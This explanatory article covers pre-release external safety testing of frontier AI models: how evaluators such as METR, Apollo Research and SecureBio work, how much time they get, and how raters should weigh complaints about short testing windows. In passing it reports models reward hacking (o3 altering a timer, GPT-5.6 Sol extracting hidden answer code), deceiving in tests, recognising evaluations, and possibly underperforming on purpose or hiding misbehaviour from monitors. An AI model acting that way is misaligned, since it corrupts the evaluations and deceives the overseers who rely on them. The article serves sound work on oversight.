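# Evaluators' Remarks About Short Testing Time as Evidence Against AI Developers

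## Who tests AI models before release, and who grades the developers

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often let outside evaluators test a new model before release. These evaluators are organisations independent of the developer, and they mostly look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Some publish their findings, and occasionally one adds a time remark, a statement that limited time or access held back its tests. The nonprofit METR made such a remark about OpenAI's o3 model in April 2025.

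A rater is a person or body that grades or ranks AI developers on their safety practice, usually with no power to demand documents from them. When an evaluator writes that it had little time with a model, the rater must decide whether the developer should lose marks. The developer may have rushed the release, the evaluator may have had other work that month, or tests of this kind may never feel finished to the people who run them. To judge which explanation is right, the rater has to know how an evaluation runs and who gives evaluators access to the model.

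### How an outside evaluation runs

An evaluator's work begins when the developer provides a checkpoint, a saved version of the model. Developers save checkpoints throughout training, which takes weeks or months, so the one an evaluator tests may differ from the model the public later gets. The news site The Decoder reported that a former technical employee called testing checkpoints bad practice, while OpenAI maintained that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

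Evaluators usually reach the model through an API, which lets their own programs send it text and receive its replies. They may need more access than this, because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests will decline many questions about pathogens, and its refusals reveal little about what it knows. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving some evaluators versions with fewer safety mitigations, along with selected results of the company's own tests. Several evaluators also got the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, and could search it for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose.

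METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its testing routine in detail. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which it expects a model to succeed half the time. The staff first set up access to the model and fix any odd behavior in the new connection. They try the model on a small set of practice tasks, then start the main run, which consists of six attempts at every task in a larger set, or about a thousand attempts in all. This takes a day in theory, but some attempts have to start over because the computing infrastructure breaks or a task turns out to have a fault. Reviewers then check the results for cheating. METR says the whole process takes at least one to two weeks of calendar time.

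Most elicitation happens in the practice stage. Elicitation means getting a model to show everything it can do, and much of it consists of finding a good scaffold, the program that gives the model tools and feeds the results of its actions back to it. The choice of scaffold can change the result a great deal. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, in November 2025, it estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes with its own scaffold. Its preliminary estimate with Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for coding work, was under an hour, although the two sets of tasks were not quite the same. An evaluator with time to test only with Codex would have reported a much weaker model.

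Elicitation also has no natural end, since a second week of work might turn up a better scaffold even if the first did not. When METR tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen in 2025, it spent about one workday on elicitation for each, less than it had spent on some earlier models. METR acknowledged that other scaffolds might draw out far more ability. No company took part in that evaluation, so METR set the time limit itself.

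Checking is also slow because people have to read what the model did. In the Codex-Max evaluation, a monitoring program went through 385 attempts and flagged 27 as possible cheating. Human reviewers confirmed 14. When METR counted those 14 as failures, its estimate fell from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. A separate review of failed attempts found seven defective tasks, and excluding them raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. Neither correction was large enough to change METR's view of the risk, but METR could not have known that before doing the work.

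More testing time does not always remove the uncertainty. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, with generous access: the final checkpoint, a version without guardrails, and the raw chain of thought. It detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR scored the cheating as failure and more than 270 hours, far beyond what its tasks can measure reliably, if it scored the cheating as success. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. A rater who reads an evaluation with tentative conclusions should therefore find out what caused the uncertainty before attributing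 it to short testing time.

The developer's own schedule can also add delays. For Codex-Max, OpenAI gave METR an early checkpoint on 4 November and a second one on the 7th. On the 11th it told METR to treat the second as final. The next day it warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR had also sent OpenAI questions about the model's training, because some of its conclusions depended on facts that only OpenAI knew. It waited five days for the most critical answers. METR based its main results on tests it ran after the bug warning, and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on the 14th.

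Evaluators report to the developer first, usually under a non-disclosure agreement, and may then publish their own account. Some outside assessors review the developer's tests instead of running their own. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and modify, OpenAI ran large experiments to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few organisations outside the major developers have the equipment to repeat such experiments, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to criticise its methods and results over several weeks, and changed some of the procedure in response.

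### The evaluators, and who admits them

A handful of organisations do most of the testing relevant here. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies what AI agents can do on their own and whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. SecureBio works on biological risk, and its Virology Capabilities Test measures how well models handle practical virology problems. Two other evaluators are government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Britain founded its institute after the first international AI safety summit in 2023, and the institute tests the most advanced models for their capabilities and the risk of misuse. According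 to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models.

All of these bodies need the developer's consent to test a model before release. Once the model is public, they can test it like any other customer. The catalogue of evaluation reports on METR's website illustrates the difference. Of its fifteen entries from March 2023 to September 2026, METR labels twelve as partnerships with the developer. The other three, done without company involvement, all concern models from DeepSeek and Qwen.

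Developers also have a large say in how an assessment proceeds once they grant access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. The paper's contributors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, so this description comes partly from people who work under such arrangements. The paper argues for stricter audits, which may be a reason to discount it a little, but METR's account of the Codex-Max evaluation broadly fits the description, since OpenAI decided when the first checkpoint arrived and which one was final.

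Government evaluators have more influence, but they still depend on developers' agreement. CAISI tests models under agreements with the companies, and signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the older partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI as ongoing. In August 2026, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the administration had still not published it the following month.

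An evaluator can lose weeks with a model for reasons unrelated to how carefully the developer works. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic left the British institute out of pre-release tests of its Mythos 5.1 model, the first such exclusion for an Anthropic model, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later in September, reports emerged that the White House had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior official's explanation was that "they're American companies", according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which relies on a newspaper account, says the administration had dropped the request by 12 October. By then Britain's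 AI minister was promising that the institute would keep its early access, as Stan (2026) reported in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*.

### System cards and the raters who read them

Most of what the public learns about testing before release comes from the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests and their results. OpenAI calls its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) "a detailed report of the work we did" to understand the model and reduce its risks. System cards are often detailed, but the developer writes them and decides how much space to give outside evaluators. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers METR's tests in one sentence, which reports that they "produced findings consistent with" the company's own judgement that the model's ability to automate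 AI research posed a low risk. The sentence leaves out how long METR had and what it would have tried with another week.

Raters work largely from published documents. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), for example, scores developers on how much they disclose. Its *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a zero on disclosure of how it acquires its training data. Beside the score, the report quotes the relevant passage from the o3 and o4-mini system card, in which OpenAI lists public information, material from partners, and information from users and its own researchers, all in general terms. This method is fair for grading disclosure, since the published text is what is being graded. Grading conduct is harder, because a rater who wants to know whether a company tested a model carefully has to infer it from what the company and its evaluators chose to publish.

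Brundage and colleagues note that most outside assessment of AI developers still relies on public information and public products, and that this information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test or whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding. A few evaluators have recently begun embedded assessments, with access close to that of the developer's own staff, but raters still see only what those evaluators publish. An evaluator's remark about short testing time is tempting evidence for raters because it describes testing conditions they otherwise know little about, and because it comes from someone other than the developer.

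### How to weigh a piece of evidence

Tempting evidence can still be weak, and there is a standard way to express how weak. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. In symbols, for a claim H and evidence E,

likelihood ratio = P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false).

Suppose a cake has sunk in the middle, and someone claims that the cook took it out of the oven too early. If 60 in 100 cakes sink when taken out early, and 20 in 100 sink even after their full time in the oven, for other reasons such as stale baking powder or too much sugar, then the likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 20, or 3. This means a cake is three times as likely to sink if the cook takes it out early as it is if the cook leaves it in for the full time.

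The probability that the cook was impatient also depends on what one believed beforehand. Suppose this cook takes one cake in five out early, which is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio of 3 gives 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. Counting gives the same result. Of 100 cakes, the cook takes 20 out early, and 12 of those sink. Of the other 80, 16 sink. So 12 of the 28 sunken cakes came out early. The evidence has more than doubled the probability that the cook was impatient, from 20%, but it is still more likely that the cook was patient.

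A cake that has not sunk is also evidence. This outcome is 40% probable if the cook was early and 80% probable otherwise, a ratio of one half, so it lowers the probability that the cook was early from 20% to about 11%. A ratio of 1 would leave that probability unchanged.

To judge whether a remark about short testing time shows that the developer rushed the release, the rater needs to estimate how often evaluators publish such remarks about rushed releases and how often they publish them about unrushed ones. The second frequency is easier to forget. If evaluators nearly always want more time than they get, and commonly say so in print, the remark will appear after careful releases almost as often as after rushed ones, and the ratio of the two frequencies will be close to 1 however sincere the evaluator was.

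## What evaluators have said about their time and access

A rater needs a record of what evaluators have published to estimate how often they remark on testing time. The longest public list of testing times is in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack writer miclchen. It covers only assessments with a stated duration, so it omits evaluators who tested a model and gave no figure. miclchen drafted the list with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, checked parts of it, and advises readers to consult the original documents for anything they need to rely on.

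Several entries match other documents. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini system card (2025) gives the same 15 days, and METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives the same two weeks. METR wrote in its newsletter that it got access to GPT-4.5 a week before release. Lucas Sato, replying to comments on METR's GPT-5 evaluation on the forum LessWrong, mentions an interim report that METR shared with OpenAI on 1 August 2025, the date miclchen also gives. miclchen quotes the remaining figures up to April 2026 from system cards, METR reports and, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a paper by Stein and colleagues. The dates for the newest model in the table come from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

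The figures measure different things. Some are working periods, the time the evaluator spent on the tests it reports. Others are access periods, the time the evaluator could use the model. A few people quote the lead time, the time between the evaluator's first access and the public release.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Stated time | Who stated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Unnamed outside testers | "a number of weeks" of access | Google DeepMind, quoted by miclchen |
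| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside testers | Early March to late June 2024 | OpenAI, quoted by miclchen |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 12 days, from dates given | METR, quoted by miclchen |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days, from dates given | METR, quoted by miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | METR, quoted by miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days of access | OpenAI, quoted by miclchen |
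| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days | OpenAI |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | "only three weeks" | METR, quoted by miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | METR, quoted by miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo Research, British institute | Less than a week | Stein and colleagues, quoted by miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | METR |
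| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | British institute | 8 days | Anthropic, quoted by miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | Anthropic, quoted by miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | British institute | 3 working days | Anthropic, quoted by miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | Anthropic, quoted by miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | OpenAI, quoted by miclchen |
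| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | None stated | METR |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio | 18 days from first access to final report | SecureBio, which gives the dates |

METR's evaluation of o3 and o4-mini is the only one in the table with figures from both the evaluator and the developer, and the two figures differ. For most of the others, the public has only one party's account.

### From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5

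OpenAI's testing dates for GPT-4o show why it matters whether a testing period includes time after release. Outside testers worked from early March to late June 2024, but the company released the model on 13 May. About two and a half months of the testing came before release, and the rest came too late to affect the decision to launch.

METR's evaluation of the first o1 models was much shorter. It received o1-mini on 28 August 2024 and o1-preview on 3 September, and stopped testing on 9 September, three days before release. METR found that neither model exceeded the best public model it had already evaluated, but it could not confidently put an upper bound on what they could do. It linked this uncertainty to its limited period of access. A little work on the scaffold had brought large gains, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. Both suggest that another week would have raised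 the scores. Of METR's early remarks, this one connects the time limit most closely to the result.

The full o1 model followed in December. In their joint report on it, the American and British government institutes, US AISI (later CAISI) and UK AISI, called their findings preliminary and their assessment partial (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They attributed this partly to testing methods that were still changing quickly. Such cautions would apply to almost any evaluation of a new model, however long the testing lasted.

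METR again had about a week to evaluate GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both released in February 2025. It called its evaluations of o1-preview, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, in April, o3 "preliminary". It had dropped the word from its report title by the time it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, although it spent less time on that model than on o3.

### The April 2025 episode

In April 2025, days before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported on the company's safety testing, citing eight people familiar with it. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the newspaper reported that testers had six months to test GPT-4 but only days to test o3. Only some testers had less than a week, according to TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*. The newspaper's sources described less thorough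 tests and too few resources, and they blamed competition with Meta, Google and xAI. One person who had tested GPT-4 recalled that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only months into testing.

Some of the criticism had little to do with testing time. OpenAI had promised to test for misuse by fine-tuning a model (training it further on selected material) to find out how much it could help someone build a biological weapon. According to the Financial Times, the company had done this only with older and weaker models. Such tests need custom data and outside experts, so extra weeks alone would not have been enough.

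Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, answered that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said automated tests had made the process more efficient, and pointed out that nobody had set a standard requirement for fine-tuning. In The Decoder's account, the company did not dispute that testing had become shorter. It argued that the tests could be faster without being worse. That is possible, but an outsider could check it only by comparing what the long and short tests found.

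The contrast with GPT-4 probably exaggerates how much testing time has shrunk. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before release, but according to miclchen it never stated how long any of them had the model. The six months may therefore be the length of the whole programme, while the "days" for o3 are the time certain individuals had. A fair comparison would set the six months against the whole o3 programme, including OpenAI's own tests, or the "days" against one expert's time with GPT-4.

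The recollection about late discoveries deserves more weight because it bears directly on whether a short test can work. If dangerous abilities take months to surface, a tester with a few days will miss them. However, the testers of 2022 had few ready-made tests and were partly inventing their methods as they went. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra four years later shows how fast a prepared evaluator can find a known kind of problem. SecureBio received the model on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. In one test, it asked the model to help get dangerous sequences past the screening that companies apply to synthetic DNA orders. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early variant refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused them all. After SecureBio's interim report, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused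 every one. A danger that nobody has built a test for may still take months to find.

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April, and METR published its evaluation the same day. METR wrote that it had done the evaluation "in a relatively short time" with only simple scaffolds, and that it expected better performance with more elicitation. Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, quotes this remark, which became well known. METR estimated time horizons of about an hour and a half for o3 and an hour and a quarter for o4-mini, and its remark is a warning that these figures may be too low.

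In the system card, OpenAI said METR's work took 15 days. METR's "only three weeks" may describe the same period, since three weeks contain 15 working days, but OpenAI did not explain how it counted. Its summary of METR's report omits the remark that the time was short but includes a broader objection, which more days with the finished o3 would not have answered. METR said that tests of a fully trained model let outsiders give only limited assurances about safety, and that testing during development might also be needed. Briefly quotes METR making a similar point, that testing a fully trained model is "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself".

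The press soon connected METR's remark with the Financial Times story. TechTwisted wrote that the compressed timeline appeared to fit reports of OpenAI hurrying its outside evaluations, and added that OpenAI denied compromising on safety. The two accounts are loosely consistent, but METR had two to three weeks, while the testers given the least time in the newspaper's story had less than one. METR's remark therefore cannot confirm the newspaper's figure. At most, it is evidence that a second organisation, this one named, wanted more time.

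Three weeks was also longer than METR's stated time with o1-mini, o1-preview, GPT-4.5 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR may have been comparing it with a model for which nobody published a figure, possibly the full o1. METR's report on that model came out in January 2025, the month after release, and METR may have kept working on it in between. Still, the published figures had gone up since February, so they don't support reading "relatively short" as a sign that OpenAI had cut METR's time.

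In that time, METR also caught o3 reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) in about 1% of all attempts. In one task, which asks the model to make code run faster, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts, for instance by altering the timer.

### OpenAI's models since GPT-5

For GPT-5, METR again reported having three weeks for testing. It received a first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. But Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* quotes Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, as saying that greater access and better methods had allowed a more meaningful evaluation than with past models. METR's assessment drew on the model's reasoning traces and on statements from OpenAI about how it had trained the model. With o3, METR had received some of OpenAI's internal results and help in interpreting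 them, and had looked for deliberate underperformance in the model's outputs, where it might not have been detectable. METR described three weeks as short in April but was pleased with the arrangement in August, so its satisfaction depended on what OpenAI shared at least as much as on the testing time.

METR had two weeks to evaluate GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but its preliminary report came only ten days after it first got access. OpenAI warned it of a bug so late that METR had two days to collect its main results before that report, and a week before publication. METR recorded the dates in an appendix without criticising them. It did write that it could not complete an exact comparison of scaffolds during the assessment, and that its sample of reasoning traces (81 transcripts) was very limited. A rater who searched the report for complaints about time would find none, though the dates suggest that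 this evaluation was more hurried than the one for o3.

According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, SecureBio assessed two pre-release checkpoints from 2 to 9 April 2026. miclchen quotes no comment from SecureBio on whether eight days were enough. In June, METR listed the kinds of access it received for GPT-5.6 Sol but gave no dates. It warned that future models might learn to hide misbehavior from OpenAI's monitoring. METR considered it impossible to rule this out in a traditional evaluation before release, because that would require deep access to OpenAI's internal systems. This concern is about access, and a longer period of the same kind of testing would not resolve it.

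The list of evaluations that accompanies METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes no METR report on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra. Other evaluators did test them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on alignment tests by the British institute and by Apollo Research, and Apollo's section is less than a page long.

SecureBio's account of GPT-6.2 Astra is the most precise about dates. After the preliminary findings of 30 October, OpenAI sent updated versions close to the final product on 6 November. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before OpenAI released the model. The lead time was 22 days. SecureBio's summary contains no complaint about time, but SecureBio did compare its work with AEF-1, a standard for outside assessments. Both AEF-1 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI mention a period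 of at least 20 business days.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's competitors have given evaluators similar or shorter periods. The British institute received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, seven days before the launch. Stein and colleagues say the institute and Apollo Research had less than a week, which is consistent with that date because evaluators have to finish some time before release. The institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5, starting on 13 November, and the model came out on 24 November. CAISI had one week with the same model, including at least two or three days of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

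The lowest figure in the table is three working days, for the British institute's work on Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo received its first checkpoint of that model on 24 January 2026, 12 days before release, but has indicated that it had less time for testing than those dates suggest. Lead time can therefore be a poor guide to how long an evaluator had to test, even when the dates are correct.

Google DeepMind's statement about Gemini 1.5 Pro is the vaguest. For a number of weeks, the company's outside testers had "black-box" access, meaning they could send the model text and read its answers but could not see inside it. The statement omits the number of weeks and the testers' names, so readers cannot compare this with METR's three weeks.

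These figures are too few to rank the companies. Several of the shortest times come from Anthropic's system cards, and a company that published no durations would not appear in the table.

### What Apollo Research has said about OpenAI

Apollo has published little about how long it had with OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's summary of Apollo's work on o3 and o4-mini contains no remark about testing time. The summary does suggest that the models' internal reasoning might allow further assessment of the risk, which is a point about access. News reports on o3 often mentioned Apollo beside METR because both had found deceptive behavior, so a reader could easily conclude that both had complained about time.

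Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* does not mention testing time either, though it does discuss the limits of Apollo's results. GPT-5 acted deceptively in 2.46% of test runs, about half the rate of o3, but in 14% of samples its reasoning identified the situation as a test of its alignment. Apollo therefore could not rule out that the model behaved better in the tests than it would elsewhere. Apollo also corrected some figures it had supplied for the system card, after adopting a stricter definition of deception in one test. With more time before release, it might have made the corrections earlier, but it did not blame the schedule.

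In September 2026, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* made a more general criticism. It said that, until recently, outside evaluators had often tested only the final checkpoint shortly before release. Apollo gave three reasons why this was insufficient: a model can do serious harm inside the company long before release, many risks depend on the company's own procedures and controls, and models can recognise when someone is testing them. Apollo was arguing for a different kind of assessment, by evaluators with the same access as employees. Two more weeks with a final checkpoint would not have addressed any of its three points.

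In November, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work within OpenAI for four months, compared with the three weeks METR had with GPT-5. They would study whether models try to subvert efforts to align or control them, including during training and in use inside the company. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

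Apollo used that freedom within three weeks, when Alex Meinke, its head of research, complained that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Apollo has some support from others. Transluce, another evaluator in the programme, said that its own pilot did not offer access comparable to an employee's. Even before Meinke's complaint, Mowshowitz had welcomed the pilots but judged that they fell short of a pledge made in September by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Meinke's complaint is Apollo's strongest public criticism of its access to OpenAI's models, and it concerns the scope of the work rather than the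 time allowed, which was four months.

### Kinds of statement

Evaluators claim very different things in these statements. The most common kind is a limitation noted in a methods section, such as METR's remarks on o1 and o3. Here the evaluator is telling readers how far to trust a result. METR had measured what o3 could do with simple scaffolds, and the model might be able to do more. The sentences that Briefly and miclchen quote don't show whether OpenAI set the three-week limit, whether METR asked for longer, or whether METR's staff had other work. METR had published its Claude 3.7 results on 4 April, less than two weeks before the o3 report.

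In an open complaint, the evaluator goes further and accuses the developer of something. Meinke claimed that OpenAI had read the agreement too narrowly. A developer can contest such a claim, as OpenAI did, and outsiders can look for the agreement's terms to see who is right. But a complaint usually leaves out the developer's reasons. OpenAI may have had grounds for confining Apollo to one part of one model's training, such as security or the staff time required, and Meinke's short statement would not reveal them.

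Sometimes an evaluator refuses to draw a conclusion. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken too long. A refusal is clearer than a caveat, since it leaves no favorable result for the developer to quote. But it does not show that the developer was unreasonable, because the evaluator may have needed more time than any developer would give. Evaluators also refuse for reasons other than time, as when METR declined to treat any of its time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol as robust because of cheating.

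Of all these statements, only the anonymous remarks to the Financial Times alleged outright that OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with competitors. People who speak anonymously can say things they would leave out of a signed report because of a confidentiality agreement or a wish to be invited back. But readers cannot tell which of the eight people were outside evaluators and which were employees, which tests they worked on, or how many days each of them had. Eight people are harder to dismiss than one disgruntled tester, and their agreement supports the general claim that testing became shorter and less thorough. It gives less support to the account of dangers in GPT-4 that were discovered late, which came from a single person.

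Developers occasionally admit that evaluators had little time. In system card passages quoted by miclchen, Anthropic described the arrangement for testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice" with "very rapid turnaround". A company has little to gain by describing its own notice as short, so readers can accept this description more readily than they would a rival's. OpenAI's figure of 15 days for o3 is a weaker disclosure because readers must judge for themselves whether that was enough. The passages quoted from Anthropic don't explain why the notice was short. The launch date may have been too early, or the version that the evaluators needed may have been ready too late.

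## What counts as a short testing window

OpenAI wrote that METR's work on o3 took 15 days, while METR put it at three weeks. Two honest parties can give different lengths for the same test because the length depends on which events they count as its start and end.

Lead time is the time from the evaluator's first access to any version of the model until the developer releases the model publicly. The access period consists of the days on which the evaluator could use the model. It may end before the release or continue after it, as it did for GPT-4o's outside testers. The working period is the time the evaluator spent on the tests it reports, including preparation and analysis. An evaluator with other projects may have access to a model for four weeks but work on it for only one. It may also keep analysing results after its access ends, so the working period is not always the shortest of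 the three.

### One test, several lengths

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 shows how much these numbers can differ. OpenAI gave METR a first checkpoint on Thursday 10 July 2025. METR shared preliminary results on Friday 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on Thursday 7 August. The lead time was therefore 28 calendar days, or 20 business days, not counting the release day. METR described its working period as three weeks, which matches the 22 calendar days from first access to preliminary results, but that period had only 16 business days by the same count.

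The access period is harder to establish because, as miclchen points out, public information does not show whether METR could still use the model after 1 August. METR's access before release lasted as long as the lead time if it could, or about three weeks if OpenAI ended it when the preliminary results arrived.

Suppose a rater expects developers to give evaluators at least 20 business days. OpenAI meets this standard exactly if the rater counts lead time, but falls four days short if the rater counts up to the preliminary results. The 20-day lead time includes the day of first access, 10 July, and excludes the day of release. A rater who also excluded 10 July, because an evaluator spends its first day setting up, would get 19.

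The same count for three other tests gives the following numbers of business days, ignoring public holidays.

| Test | First access to results | First access to release |
|---|---|---|
| METR, o1-preview (2024) | 4 | 7 |
| METR, GPT-5 (2025) | 16 | 20 |
| METR, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (2025) | 8 | 11 |
| SecureBio, GPT-6.2 Astra (2026) | 14 | 16 |

"Results" here means the end of testing for o1-preview, the preliminary results for GPT-5 and Codex-Max, and the final report for GPT-6.2 Astra. The end date for Codex-Max is 19 November, when METR published its report. Only the GPT-5 test reaches 20 days, and only when measured by lead time.

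Lead time is the easiest period for an outsider to calculate because it requires only two dates, but it is also the most likely to make the developer look better than it should. For example, Apollo's 12-day lead time for Claude Opus 4.6 began on a Saturday and contained only eight business days, and Apollo had even less time than that for its tests. The working period is closer to what a rater wants to know, but usually only the evaluator can provide it. Raters who survey developers about how long their evaluators had should therefore specify which period they mean, or the answers will not be comparable.

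### Short compared with the developer's past

A testing window is short only relative to something else. A rater might compare it with the time the same developer allowed before, the time its rivals allow, a written norm, or the time the evaluator needed to answer its question. These comparisons can give different results for the same window.

People who write that a developer "shortened" its testing are comparing it with the developer's earlier testing. METR's work for OpenAI is the best series for checking this, because the evaluator stays the same. METR had o1-preview for six days in September 2024 and GPT-4.5 for seven days in February 2025. It reported three weeks each for o3 in April and GPT-5 that summer, then two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. METR gave no duration for GPT-5.6 Sol.

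The figures in the series are not all measured the same way, since the seven days for GPT-4.5 are how long METR had access to the model, while the three weeks for o3 are time spent working on the evaluation. Testing time still rose in early 2025. METR could have tested GPT-4.5 for at most seven days, and even OpenAI's lower figure for o3, 15 days, is more than twice as long.

Testing time also fell from three weeks to two, but METR had a narrower question to answer the second time. In its GPT-5 evaluation, METR had already considered what further incremental development might bring. It defined this as a capability gain no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5, with no changes to the model's design or powers that would matter for risk. For Codex-Max, METR mainly had to check whether the new model stayed within those limits, and it concluded that it did. OpenAI may still have allowed too little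 time, but the shorter window does not establish that the company had become less careful.

METR made its best-known remark, the one about o3, while its testing time was rising. The TechCrunch article that spread the remark presented METR's time with o3 as short compared with its testing of o1. METR had o1-preview and o1-mini for less than two weeks each, so the comparison makes sense only with its test of the full o1. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists that test as "Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1", dated 31 January 2025.

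METR did not say how long its o1 test lasted, so an outsider cannot calculate how much shorter the o3 test was. If some of the o1 testing took place after OpenAI released the model, the difference would also be weak evidence of how much time OpenAI allowed before each release.

### Six months for GPT-4, days for o3

The most dramatic claim about OpenAI's past comes from the Financial Times report, which contrasted six months of testing for GPT-4 with days for o3. One wiki turned this into a "95%+ reduction" in testing time. Six months is about 180 days, so cutting testing to a week would be a reduction of about 96%.

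The wiki's error was to compare the length of a whole testing programme with the time given to a single tester. If a developer invites ten testers one after another and gives each of them a week, its programme lasts ten weeks. If it later invites all ten at once and again gives each of them a week, the programme lasts one week. Comparing the first programme's ten weeks with one tester's week in the second gives a reduction of 90%, even though every tester had as much time as before.

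The six months for GPT-4 probably describe a programme of this kind, while the "days" for o3 were the time some individual testers had. METR, which also tested o3 before release, had at least 15 days. Using 15 days in the same faulty calculation gives a reduction of about 92%, and using METR's own figure of three weeks gives 88%. The result depends heavily on which tester one picks, which is a good reason to distrust it.

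A sound comparison would use the time the same evaluator had with each model. METR is one such evaluator, since its list of evaluations includes a March 2023 report on GPT-4, but there is no published duration for that work. Testing may well have become much shorter, as eight people told the newspaper, but the published figures are not enough to calculate a percentage.

### Short compared with rivals

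A developer that gives evaluators a week is not unusually hasty if every other developer does the same, although all of them may be hasty. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) surveyed published evaluation reports and found that evaluators still typically get "days rather than weeks". Their survey covers the same kind of incomplete public record as miclchen's list, but it agrees with most of its figures. By this comparison, METR's three weeks with o3 and GPT-5 were generous.

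Comparisons between companies work best when the evaluator and the date are the same. METR's evaluations in February 2025 come closest to this. METR had access to GPT-4.5 for seven days and did most of its reported work on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week, which suggests that OpenAI was no hastier than Anthropic.

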